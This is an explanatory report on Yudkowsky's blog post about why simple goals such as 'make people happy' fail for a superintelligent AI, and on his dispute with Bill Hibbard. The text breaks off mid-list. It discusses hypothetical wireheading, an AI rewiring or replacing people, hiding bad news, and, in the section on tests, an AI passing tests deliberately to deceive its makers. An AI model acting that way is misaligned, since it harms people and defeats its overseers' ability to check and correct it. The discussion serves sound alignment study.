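# Yudkowsky's "Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness": how simple goals for a friendly AI go wrong

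## Which plan was the post answering?

"Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness" is a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky about how to give an AI far smarter than people a goal that turns out well for them. Yudkowsky argues that simple goals such as "make people happy" end in disaster once the AI is powerful enough, and that the obvious fixes lead to different disasters. The post appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog written mostly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, and is now also on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of that blog. A later LessWrong thread that reran the post gives its original date as 30 August 2008.

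Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit in California. The "Friendliness" in his title is a technical term. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) used "Friendly AI" to mean both a field of knowledge and what that knowledge would let people build, and he capitalized the F to distinguish it from ordinary friendliness. A Friendly AI is a highly capable AI whose goals make its effects good for humanity. It need not be warm or good company. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, it need not even be sentient, and researchers have used the term "AI alignment" instead since about 2015.

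In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI far better than any human at finding ways to reach its goals. Much then depends on how it gets those goals. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal follows some of the AI's behaviour and makes that behaviour more likely. A utility function is a rule that scores possible states of the world, and the AI chooses the actions it expects to lead to a high score. Such a function can score things the AI only infers, whereas reward reaches the AI through its sensors.

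### Hibbard's proposal

Yudkowsky was answering a real plan, proposed by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard wrote about visualization for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, but he devoted a 2001 column, *Super-intelligent Machines*, to machine intelligence. Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and much more intelligent ones soon after that. He began by rejecting Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm people, arguing that laws are ambiguous and that someone has to judge how they apply. He did not like the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

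He wanted emotions instead of laws. He thought that learning is essential to intelligence, and that a creature that learns needs values to reinforce some of its behaviour and discourage the rest. In animals these values are eating, reproduction and avoiding pain, and in an intelligent machine they could be unconditional love for all humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are not. The intelligent machine would keep learning how to act, but its standard for recognising happiness would stay fixed.

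"Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness" is a sequel to *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which quoted the plan up to this point, but Hibbard had gone further. He wanted the machine to learn to predict future human happiness, much as investors use learning machines to predict prices, and to take those predictions as its reward. Measures such as health and wealth could be used the same way. He also warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, since that might reward behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who loves her children, valuing each one and putting her energy where a child needs it.

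He had also considered smaller hazards. A machine that wanted human company might force itself on people who would rather be alone, so it should gain from company only when people wanted it there. It should also have no interests of its own, because people would not understand its thinking well enough to resolve a conflict between its interests and theirs.

So Hibbard had already seen one way a machine rewarded for happiness could kill people, and a summary that leaves this out is unfair to him. Still, "a mother's love" describes the result he hoped for. The only mechanism in the column is the trained recogniser and the predictions built on it. Yudkowsky attacked that mechanism, and a reward can have loopholes just as a law can.

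### The dispute, 2003 to 2012

Hibbard (2003) started the argument on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, with *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a criticism of the Singularity Institute's guidelines for Friendly AI. His main complaint was political. He argued that corporations and governments would own the largest AIs and that corporations would give theirs the value of profit and governments the value of power, unless a strong public movement forced regulation on them. The guidelines also did not rigorously define words such as "good" and "mistaken", so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself.

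Yudkowsky (2003) answered within hours. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the problem is people doing it by accident. He feared that someone would get the definitions wrong. He said that arguing over whose values an AI should have amounted to arguing over who got to commit suicide. He admitted that his own theory was incomplete and that this was alarming.

Later that month he challenged Hibbard to describe one regulation in enough detail to enforce it. On 29 May Hibbard (2003) proposed that any machine that learns, and that can perform more than some number of operations per second (he guessed 10<sup>15</sup>), must have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. An algorithm trained by experts in human behaviour would recognise that happiness in faces, voices and body language. The proposal restated the 2001 plan as a draft law. Hibbard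 thought enforcement would be hard, and sketched both a government monopoly modelled on the Manhattan Project and a looser scheme of licensed projects with inspectors inside the design teams.

Yudkowsky objected the same day, using an early form of the later smiley-face example. "Euphoride", evidently an imaginary drug that makes people blissful, would satisfy the regulation. So would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The AI would appear to work as long as it lacked the physical means to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried.

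Hibbard (2003), replying on 30 May, thought that this treated an intelligent system as if it had only reflexes. He argued that an intelligent system builds a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. Such a model would connect human happiness with family life, food, shelter, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. Babies start with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles, which grow into a rich set of values about their mothers. He gave himself as an example, saying that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but his model of the world never led him to think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

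Hibbard's example works for a husband, but he presumably cared about his wife in many ways besides enjoying the sound of her voice, while the regulation he had drafted the day before gave the AI one value to start from. He needed a reason to expect that value to grow in an AI as it does in a child, but he only asserted that it will in "any truly intelligent AI". His other complaint was stronger. He argued that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any definition of values tied to something observable, and that guidelines without such definitions leave a loophole for whoever builds the AI. Yudkowsky had no full specification of his own to offer in response.

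In 2006 Yudkowsky took up the dispute in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The book came out in 2008, with the chapter titled *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. In the draft, Yudkowsky separated philosophical failure, in which people build the wrong thing, from technical failure, in which they misunderstand what their own code does. He used Hibbard's plan as an example of technical failure, alongside a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks and that had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class, and whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" if an AI with that code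 hard-wired into it had the power. In *Magical Categories*, he later recalled this second question as a statement about what Hibbard's AI ends up doing.

Hibbard read a draft that June and made three complaints by email (Hibbard, 2006). He wrote that he had never proposed neural networks like the army's. He also argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human being, which tiny pictures would not fool. Finally, he said he had already replaced the hard-wiring, in a 2004 paper, with two sets of learning processes. One set learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is reinforced when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded for the happiness that the first set recognises.

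In his reply of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky said he saw no relevant difference between the old design and the new one. He explained that he had singled Hibbard out because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, and Hibbard had published the idea in what Yudkowsky called a peer-reviewed AI journal. (Hibbard calls the piece a "column".) Yudkowsky offered to add a footnote pointing readers to Hibbard's rebuttal.

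Hibbard then asked him to criticise a stronger version, whose terms survive in Yudkowsky's email of 12 June 2006:

- The AI recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning how as people change.
- It counts the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it gains nothing by killing unhappy people.
- It combines people's happiness by a method such as averaging, which gives it no motive simply to raise or lower their number.
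- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness, and so concentrates on people who need help.
- It models what makes each person happy in the long term, and how people affect one another's happiness.

Several of these clauses address real difficulties, and the second closes the gap that Hibbard had pointed out in 2001. Yudkowsky likened the list to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. He worried that the AI might not classify new cases as its makers wished, even if it could tell the cases apart. In a last email on 15 June, Hibbard (2006) replied that people broadly agree on what counts as a human, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the consensus. He now rejected hard-wired recognition, and added that he would intervene if someone set out to build a superintelligence based on his 2001 paper.

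Hibbard's public answer, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), was shorter and angrier. He argued that the smiley-face scenario made two contradictory assumptions: that the AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy, and that it is too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face. He attributed this to a preference for drama over reason. He also objected that reinforcement learning is a framework for separating an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, not a particular algorithm. This is in tension with his first point, because if motives and means are separate, greater intelligence gives the AI better means, but it takes a further argument to show that its motives improve too. Whether an advanced AI would understand what people meant, and act on it, remained in dispute long afterwards.

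Yudkowsky took up the charge of contradiction in "Magical Categories" on 24 August 2008, and "Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness" followed six days later. Hibbard changed his mind about the plan in September 2012. By then its goal had become the "long-term life satisfaction" of all other intelligent minds. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged that an AI with this goal would maximise its reward by modifying humans so that it could satisfy them more easily. He credited a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter and a paper by Daniel Dewey for the general problem. He maintained that the claim about tiny smiling faces was still an error, but said that his admission of the true error had made it moot.

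In 2003 Yudkowsky had raised two objections, the drug and the mannequins. Hibbard's concession covers the first, though he did not acknowledge this. Giving people a drug so that they register as happy is one way of modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy, and Hibbard had dismissed that objection at the time with the remark about his wife. He never accepted the mannequin objection. From 2012 both men held that the 2001 plan would fail, but they disagreed about how.

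### Why such a plan looks sound

At the start of the post, Yudkowsky wonders what people could be thinking when they propose to reinforce a superintelligence with human smiles. He admits that one never knows what others are thinking, but guesses that they are using qualitative reasoning, which means reasoning about which quantities raise or lower others, without exact amounts. Psychologists and AI researchers study it as a small field of its own.

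Yudkowsky's example is a pot of water on a stove. Turning up the burner heats the water faster. Once the water boils, a higher flame makes it boil away faster, until none is left. A cook who knows this but has no timer can't work out how many minutes the water will take, but does know which way to turn the knob and to check that the pot hasn't boiled dry. Yudkowsky thinks that much of common sense consists of reasoning like this, and that people mostly rely on it.

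Applied to the AI, the reasoning is that happier people smile more, and smiles reinforce whatever the AI has just been doing, so it does more of the things that make people happy. Each of these effects is positive and happiness is good, so more of this AI's work means a happier and better world, and its makers should switch it on.

Yudkowsky's guess only partly fits Hibbard. The core of Hibbard's plan does consist of plus and minus signs, with positive reinforcement for happiness and negative for unhappiness. But he arrived at it by considering the weakness of laws and the biology of learning, and when he warned about average happiness, he was looking for where a plus sign would lead to a terrible outcome. Yudkowsky gives no evidence about how Hibbard or anyone else arrived at such a plan. The guess may better explain why the idea appeals to people who hear it for the first time. Yudkowsky's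 case against the plan doesn't depend on the guess, since a plan can fail whatever made it attractive.

Rough reasoning is good enough in a kitchen partly because the cook stays at the stove and can adjust. Yudkowsky credits much of the success of qualitative planning to the human ability to change the plan when something unexpected comes up. He expects the worst surprises from a superintelligence to come only after it is too late for its makers to change the plan.

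## How does each repaired version of the plan fail?

Yudkowsky tells readers to list the plan's problems themselves before he gives his own list, and to score themselves on how deeply they state a problem, not on how many cases they find. His list has three problems, and he repairs the plan after each of the first two. Each repaired version has the next problem on the list.

### Smiles without happiness

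The first problem is that smiles have causes other than happiness. Happiness is the usual cause among people and the first that comes to mind, but a creative planner invents new ways to produce what it wants. Yudkowsky compares this with food. Hunter-gatherers ate what they hunted or gathered, but humans later invented farming, and some hospital patients are now fed through a drip. He expects a superintelligence to search more widely than humans did and find stranger methods.

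While the AI is weak, it can only get smiles by pleasing the people around it. Once it has its own nanotechnology, it can manufacture the easiest-to-make object that it counts as a smile. A perfect definition of a human smile would not help, because the AI could still take people's faces, wire them into smiles and make copies.

Hibbard's AI had an even shorter route, because its reward depended on what its sensors picked up. It could take them over and feed itself pictures of smiles. AI researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats could stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. Such an AI still wouldn't leave people alone, because it would need resources to keep the pictures coming and would try to get as many as possible. Yudkowsky assumes here that the AI pursues reward itself, and without limit. An AI that had only picked up habits from being rewarded would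 have no such motive.

The first repair replaces the reward with a utility function. The AI now uses its sensors only to learn about the world, and it chooses the plan that it expects to leave the most happiness in the world. Yudkowsky had explained the calculation in a 2007 post, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. For each action, the AI multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability given that action, then adds up the results. In his example, a sister has pneumonia, and the outcome is worth 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. She has a 90 per cent chance of living with penicillin and a 30 per cent chance without it, so giving it scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3.

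These values depend on what happens to the sister, not on what anyone later sees or believes, so forging a letter that reports her recovery would leave the score at 0.3. Similarly, when the AI considers feeding its camera pictures of smiles, it uses its present model to predict how much happiness there would be in the world afterwards. It predicts that people would be no happier, so the plan scores badly, even though carrying it out would fool the AI.

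Hibbard later worked out a formal version of this repair in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which responded to an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau that AI agents will tamper with their own observations to raise their utility, whatever the state of the world. He proposed defining utility over a model of the environment that the agent learns from its observations and actions. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) acknowledged that errors in the model become errors in the goal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) found that an agent that scores states of the world may still wirehead, because some utility functions favour self-delusion directly. The repair therefore removes the incentive to fake the pictures only if the utility function scores the right things.

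### What the AI counts as happiness

Yudkowsky's second problem is how the repaired AI defines happiness. He imagines a tiny agent that consists mostly of a reward centre holding a very large number. If this agent fits the AI's definition of a happy being, the AI can fill the world with happiness very efficiently by building more of them. The AI's makers would not have told it that such agents don't count, because they would never have thought of them.

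In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues that the AI can't simply work out what its programmers meant. He starts with a fuller version of the story about the army's tank detector. The researchers trained the network on half of their 200 photographs, and it sorted the other half without a mistake, but it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's photographs. The researchers' test didn't reveal the problem because the test photographs had the same link between tanks and cloudy weather as the training photographs.

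The story probably isn't true. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* the writer Gwern collected versions going back to 1992 and traced the likely origin to a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. The researchers Fredkin was asking about had built their data set to avoid the flaw. Gwern thinks the story exaggerates a real kind of error, and that AI systems optimising for the wrong utility function are a larger risk. That is also Yudkowsky's worry, so his argument largely holds without the story.

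He then gives a made-up data set. The AI trains on three smiles as positive examples and eight negative examples, which are frowns, cats, boats and cars. After becoming a superintelligence, it meets new things, including a fourth smile, some galaxies and two molecular smiley faces. One concept that fits the training data accepts only the four smiles, and another also accepts the molecular faces. Nothing in the data favours either, so the AI's choice depends on how it generalises, and the concept it picks may not be the one its makers want.

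The number of concepts that fit is enormous. An earlier post, *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, shows why with an example about which days are good for tennis. If the sky has three possible values, and temperature, humidity and wind have two each, there are 24 kinds of day. A concept includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2<sup>24</sup>, or 16,777,216, possible concepts. Each labelled kind of day halves the number that still fit. After 23 labels, two concepts remain, which differ only on the one unseen kind of day. In general, half of the remaining concepts include any given unseen case, so a learner that treats all concepts as equally likely learns nothing about new cases.

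A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2<sup>65536</sup> possible images, and 2 raised to the power 2<sup>65536</sup> ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. These numbers are far too large for any amount of data to cover. Learning therefore depends almost entirely on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some concepts over others.

One commenter on *Magical Categories* objected that by this reasoning neural networks could never work, yet they often do. The commenter thought a learner should prefer the simplest concept that fits the data. This is a good reply to the counting argument taken alone, which shows only that a learner can't choose a concept from data without a bias. To show that the AI would get happiness wrong, Yudkowsky also has to show that an ordinary bias, such as a preference for simplicity, would miss the boundary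 people want.

Yudkowsky argues that what counts as a smile depends on why someone is sorting the examples. Hibbard thought it obvious that a molecular smiley face is not a smile, but someone sorting artworks might find it just as obvious that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. Yudkowsky's other example is Terri Schiavo, an American patient whose life support was the subject of a long legal fight. Photographs of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody then was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labelled the photographs. People settle such cases by moral reasoning that they do only when the case arises. He calls the resulting categories unnatural, meaning that an AI would not arrive at their boundaries just by trying to predict the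 world.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, disagreed in the comments. He thought that intelligence requires forming deep and reliable abstractions, and that a superintelligence that had learned from vast and varied data would not accidentally confuse smiling faces with happy people. Because people argue about right and wrong all the time, a machine would need a good model of their morals to predict them. Legg did not claim that the machine would adopt those morals, but he suspected that its makers could open up its "brain", find its model of happiness or kindness, and make that the goal without much trouble.

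Yudkowsky replied, as he had to Hibbard, that telling the two apart doesn't settle which of them the AI will count as positive. He also thought that learning to predict people would lead the AI to a different concept from the one its makers want. If Bob believes that a locked safe contains a diamond, anyone trying to predict what Bob will do needs to know that he believes it, but not whether it's true. Likewise, an AI that predicts people needs to know what they will approve of, which includes cocaine and arguments whose flaws they haven't noticed. It doesn't need to work out what they would approve of if they knew the facts and had time to think.

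This is a stronger reply to Legg's optimism about the goal than to his point about knowledge. If the makers search the AI for a concept to use, they may pick out "what gets people to say yes" and mistake it for "what is good". Hibbard's 2004 revision, in which human agreement corrects the AI's idea of happiness, has the same weakness. Yudkowsky thought it would lead the AI to mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. Still, whether a learner's bias matches human categories is an empirical question, and neither man had such a machine to examine.

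### When happiness is all it wants

For the second repair, Yudkowsky supposes that some unspecified technique gives the AI exactly the human concept of happiness. He knows this skips over a lot. People may not all mean the same thing by the word, and what they mean may be inconsistent, like the idea of an omnipotent being that can make a rock too heavy for it to lift.

The third problem is that an act can increase happiness and still be wrong. For example, the AI might wire everyone's brain for permanent bliss. A defender can say that this isn't real happiness, or that the AI wouldn't do it because people would be unhappy to see it coming. Neither reply applies to Yudkowsky's next example. A woman leaves on a one-way voyage to a distant supercluster of galaxies, at close to the speed of light. Her parents will probably never hear from her again, and they are a little sad but proud. Then the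 ship is lost with everyone on board. An AI that values only happiness has no reason to tell her parents, since the news would only make them unhappy.

The parents' state of mind is the same before and after the accident. If it was happiness before, a defender can hardly say that an accident light years away made it stop being happiness. A defender who insists on this anyway, and excludes every other bad case the same way, is using "happiness" to mean "good", and the plan is then to build an AI that does what is good. Yudkowsky uses the term "magical category" for a simple word that is supposed to cover everything its users want from the AI.

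An AI whose goal was ordinary happiness would tell even the largest lie for the smallest gain in happiness. It might also kill everyone and replace them with beings who don't mind living happily in a jar, since the plan counts happiness as good but doesn't count death as bad. Hibbard's 2006 version, which treated the dead as maximally unhappy, would discourage the killing but not the lying.

Yudkowsky thinks an AI that pushes the world hard towards happiness could remove human knowledge from it as a side effect, without being hostile to truth or having any reason to notice the loss. He compares this to what happened while Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was beating Garry Kasparov. The number of pieces on white squares minus the number on black squares kept changing, though neither player was trying to change it. Yudkowsky says that neither cared about it, but a commenter pointed out that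 chess players do, because the figure helps to show how useful their bishops are. This suggests that an AI would protect some truths, but only those that happened to serve its goal.

### Why tests would miss all three

A weak AI would pass its tests under any of these goals. To illustrate with numbers invented for this report, suppose an AI has 100 units of effort and earns one point for each unit it uses to cheer people up. A strong AI also has a shortcut that takes 20 units to set up and then earns 1,000 points for every further unit.

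| The AI's goal | Best plan while weak | Best plan once strong | What people get from the strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the smiles it sees | Cheer people up: 100 points | Feed its camera pictures: 80,000 points | Nothing |
| Happiness in the world, as it has learned the word | Cheer people up: 100 points | Build tiny agents: 80,000 points | Nothing |
| Happiness in exactly the human sense | Cheer people up: 100 points | Rewire brains: 80,000 points | Bliss, and the loss of whatever else they valued |

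The first repair removes the score for fake pictures, and the second removes it for tiny agents, but each leaves another shortcut. The weak AI behaves the same way in all three rows, so its makers can't tell by watching it which goal it has or whether that goal is good.

The result doesn't depend on the figure of 1,000. The AI has 80 units of effort left after the set-up, so the shortcut scores higher as soon as it earns more than 100/80, or 1.25, points per unit. At that point a maximiser moves all of its effort at once, because every unit left on cheering people up lowers its total. An AI that wanted only 100 points might behave better, because it would have no use for the other 79,900 and no reason to seize resources for them. But it could still prefer the shortcut, which would reach 100 points with 20.1 units of effort instead of 100.

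The example also assumes a sudden rise in power. If the shortcut improved slowly, the first AI to take it would gain only a few points, and would probably be weak enough for its makers to notice and stop it. A commenter named Aron objected at the time that the post relied on an overwhelming assumption of a "Terminator series hard takeoff". Aron expected many groups of AIs with different levels of ability, which would have reason to stop any one of them from racing ahead, to protect their own survival. Aron also thought that someone in 2025 with a less-than-human AI to help would be much better placed to solve these problems. Another commenter asked in reply what a less-than-human AI could do to a superhuman one. That question matters only if one system does get far ahead of the rest, which Aron doubted.

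A slow rise would not make tests reliable if the AI could plan ahead. A commenter on *Magical Categories* noted that the smiles a weak AI gets by pleasing its programmers are negligible compared with what it could get later by copying faces. Its main reason to behave well would therefore be to deceive them. In the numbers above, if good behaviour raised its chance of becoming strong by one percentage point, that would be worth 800 points, eight times what it can get by cheering people up. It would pass the tests deliberately, and keep passing them after it had found the shortcut.

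### From smiles to answers

The next day, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky stated each problem in a shallow form and a deep one. The shallow forms are faces wired into smiles, tiny agents with high happiness counters, and humanity's replacement by contented beings in jars. A designer could ban each of these, but the deep problems would remain. A superintelligence finds routes to its goal that its makers didn't have in mind, a predictor wouldn't naturally draw the boundaries of moral categories where people do, and strong optimisation for only some human values need not turn out well overall.

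Yudkowsky then applies this to an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions and so seems to avoid the difficulty. People who suggest it often say it would need no goals. He disagrees, because it must still choose what to learn, how to think, and which of countless possible answers to give. People overlook this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, even though it takes a watch and the skill to read it. With the wrong goal, an Oracle might fill the universe with tiny users asking tiny, easy questions.

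Yudkowsky doesn't fully support this last step. An Oracle has to search hard for good answers, but it would manufacture users only if its score rose with the number of questions answered anywhere in the world. An Oracle that scored only its answer to the question it was asked would have no reason to. Yudkowsky said that making an Oracle care only about answering its programmers' questions, in the way they meant them, was itself a large problem of Friendly AI, though he did not say that an Oracle was impossible. In the comments he added that he reconsidered how much safety the idea would provide every year or so, because Nick Bostrom thought it might be important.

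Yudkowsky had heard a suggestion to give the Oracle infinite negative utility for any effect on the world except through its answers. But a computer can't run without such effects. Its hard drive spins, and the moving parts pull very slightly on everything around them. Every action open to the Oracle, including doing nothing, then scores minus infinity, so it has no basis for choosing among them. Allowing for uncertainty doesn't help, because even a tiny probability of an infinite loss makes the expected score minus infinity. The designer meant only effects large enough to matter, and would have to explain to the AI which ones those are.

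## Why is maximum happiness not enough, and what did Yudkowsky propose instead?

"Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness" came between two longer series of posts. Yudkowsky had just finished one on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, which LessWrong Wiki's *Metaethics sequence* dates mostly to between 20 June and 22 August 2008. In December he began another, called Fun Theory, on what makes life worth living. The post is not listed in *Metaethics sequence* or among the 26 posts in the wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence*, but it is related to both series. It takes a premise from the metaethics series, and its third problem, that an AI could maximise ordinary human happiness and still do terrible things, leads to the Fun Theory question of what else a good future needs.

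### Why a smarter AI would not correct its own goal

People often tell Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would see that filling the world with tiny happy agents is stupid. He replies that "stupid" here means low in the human ranking of preferences, and an AI with different preferences has no reason to agree.

He had argued for this in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, posted on 26 June 2008. A mind is a physical system, so accepting an argument is a physical event in it, such as a transistor putting out +3 volts. Someone could build an almost identical system in which the same transistor puts out −3 volts at that moment. So for any argument, there is a possible mind that it doesn't persuade. An AI has no self apart from its program. He thinks people resist this because they picture a ghost in the machine, a reasonable inner self that reads the program and can refuse to run it. An AI's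 makers can have it review its own goals, but the standards it uses will also come from its program.

The same holds for beliefs about facts. Suppose two minds each draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One expects the next ball to be red with probability 5/7, the result of Laplace's rule of adding one to each colour's count. The other expects red with probability 2/7. Both follow the laws of probability, but they differ because they began with different assumptions about the barrel.

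One commenter, a self-described moral realist, proposed giving an AI a lot of knowledge about what humans think is right and letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would be running when it made that judgement, and where the code had come from. The commenter answered that if anyone knew that today, the AI wouldn't be smarter than a human. Even if that is true, it gives no reason to expect the unknown code to reach conclusions people would endorse.

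In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, posted on 10 August, Yudkowsky turned the point into a parable. The members of an imaginary species care above all about making correct heaps of pebbles, but can't say what makes a heap correct. They accept heaps of 23 and 29. An ancient leader named Biko declared heaps of 91 correct, and his people took centuries to reject them. They later fought a war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. Readers can work out that a correct heap has a prime number of pebbles, though the pebblesorters have not. The incorrect heaps are not prime, since 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103.

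The pebblesorters are about to build AI, and they aren't worried. They assume that even if Biko had built an AI to make heaps of 91 pebbles, it would have become smart enough to see its mistake and rewrite its goal. An AI with that goal would know that 91 is not prime, and probably that its makers' descendants would come to hate heaps of 91. But it would keep making them, because its goal contains nothing about primes.

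A commenter objected that a superintelligence would easily spot the primes, so the pebblesorters would be safe if they programmed it to make "correct" heaps. Shane Legg raised a similar objection to "Magical Categories". The reply to both is that the makers would still have to aim the AI at what they mean by "correct", which they can't define.

The premise is only that, for any moral argument, some possible mind would reject it. This doesn't show how common such minds would be among the AIs people actually build, so Yudkowsky needs more to predict disaster. But it is enough to establish that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals.

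### What a good life has besides pleasure

If an AI's makers must supply its values, they need to know what those values are. Fun Theory is Yudkowsky's attempt at part of the answer. He describes it as the field that asks how much fun the universe can hold and whether people will ever run out of it. It also covers challenge, novelty, freedom and living by one's own efforts. Critics such as George Orwell had remarked that writers can't seem to imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live. Yudkowsky worried that people would not work for a future they couldn't picture enjoying. He tests each proposed part of a good future by asking whether readers, on reflection, would want it for themselves and others.

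Philosophers had made such lists before. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* reproduces William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures value for their own sake. It includes pleasure and happiness, along with knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

Yudkowsky also wrote fiction about near misses. In "Failed Utopia #4-2" (dated 21 January 2009 on LessWrong), an AI expects men and women to be happier apart. It puts them on different planets and gives them made-to-order partners. Readers disagreed a lot about how bad this would be.

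In *Value is Fragile*, published a week later on 29 January, Yudkowsky made his most sweeping claim, that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind seeks the feelings that people enjoy most but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

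Yudkowsky argues that a capable AI need not have humanlike boredom, even though boredom is useful. An AI that wants gold has to try new places to dig, but he says it would explore only for as long as it expected exploring to lead to more gold. After that it would keep digging in the best place it had found. An AI with a million experiences ahead of it might try a thousand different ones, then repeat the best one for the other 999,000. Humans go on wanting novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky thinks is a quirk of how they evolved.

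How fragile value is depends on how its parts combine. Suppose there are ten values, each scored from 0 to 1. If a future's worth is the sum of the scores, setting one to 0 lowers the maximum total by a tenth. If it is their product, setting one to 0 makes the whole future worthless. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, also considers value as a product of factors when discussing why a near-ideal future may be hard to reach. The boredom example favours multiplication, since few people would call an eternity of one repeated moment 90 per cent as good as the best future. But some values seem less essential, since a world where nobody cared about reputation might be only slightly worse than this one, or might even be better.

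Yudkowsky does not claim that every loss would be fatal. In a post from earlier that January, *In Praise of Boredom*, he picked sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would do the most harm, though he called the exercise a fool's errand. His examples make a good case for those three. For the general claim, he mostly refers readers to his earlier posts and says he would need to go back through three-quarters of them.

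### Could universal bliss be the right answer?

Yudkowsky asked whether brains wired for permanent happiness would be the greatest fulfilment of humanity's potential. A commenter replied, "Why not just bite the bullet and say yes?"

The best-known argument that happiness is not enough comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they were. If so, they care about something besides how their lives feel.

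Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure makes a life go well, have answers to this. The philosopher Roger Crisp suggested in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006) that people came to admire accomplishment because it was useful to their ancestors, and now mistake it for something good in itself. The refusal may also come partly from a dislike of change. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. Nearly half of those told nothing about their real lives chose to stay. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* recommends David Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* as a more nuanced alternative to wireheading. Pearce wants to replace suffering with degrees of bliss, so that people would still respond to good and bad news.

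Yudkowsky himself argues against a different opponent, who says that wired-in bliss isn't *real* happiness. He compares this to the "No True Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone says that no Scotsman would do a certain thing and, when shown a Scotsman who did, replies that no *true* Scotsman would. He asks whether this opponent would have called the effect of cocaine happiness in another context. A commenter who had tried cocaine once replied that they didn't count the euphoria as real happiness because they knew it came from a drug, but probably would have if someone had slipped them the drug just after they had saved a life. The feeling would have been the same in both cases, so whether people call it real happiness must depend on something other than the feeling.

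A careful hedonist can avoid the fallacy by stating a rule in advance. Fred Feldman has discussed a version of hedonism in which pleasure in something false counts for less. This deals with Yudkowsky's example of the parents who don't know that their daughter's ship is lost, without stretching the word "happiness". But it also makes truth part of the goal, and an AI could satisfy that goal by wiring everyone to take intense pleasure in the fact that two and two make four. The designer would need another rule to exclude that, and perhaps more rules after it, until the goal looked much like "whatever is good".

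None of this answers the commenter, who accepts the bliss as real and wants it. But hedonism, the view that only happiness makes a life go well, doesn't settle whether an AI may rewire people who object, or kill them and put happier beings in their place. A hedonist can oppose both. Even a hedonist who would allow them might hesitate, because if hedonism were wrong, nobody would be left to notice once the AI had rewired everyone.

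### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's alternative was for the AI to work out what people would want, which leaves the question about bliss open. He had described it four years earlier in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). His example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is in box B. Handing Fred box A would do as he says without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew the facts his volition. The AI would extrapolate it further than this, by asking what people would want under four changes:

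- **If they knew more.** Fred would then ask for box B.
- **If they thought faster.** Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see a simple way to do it.
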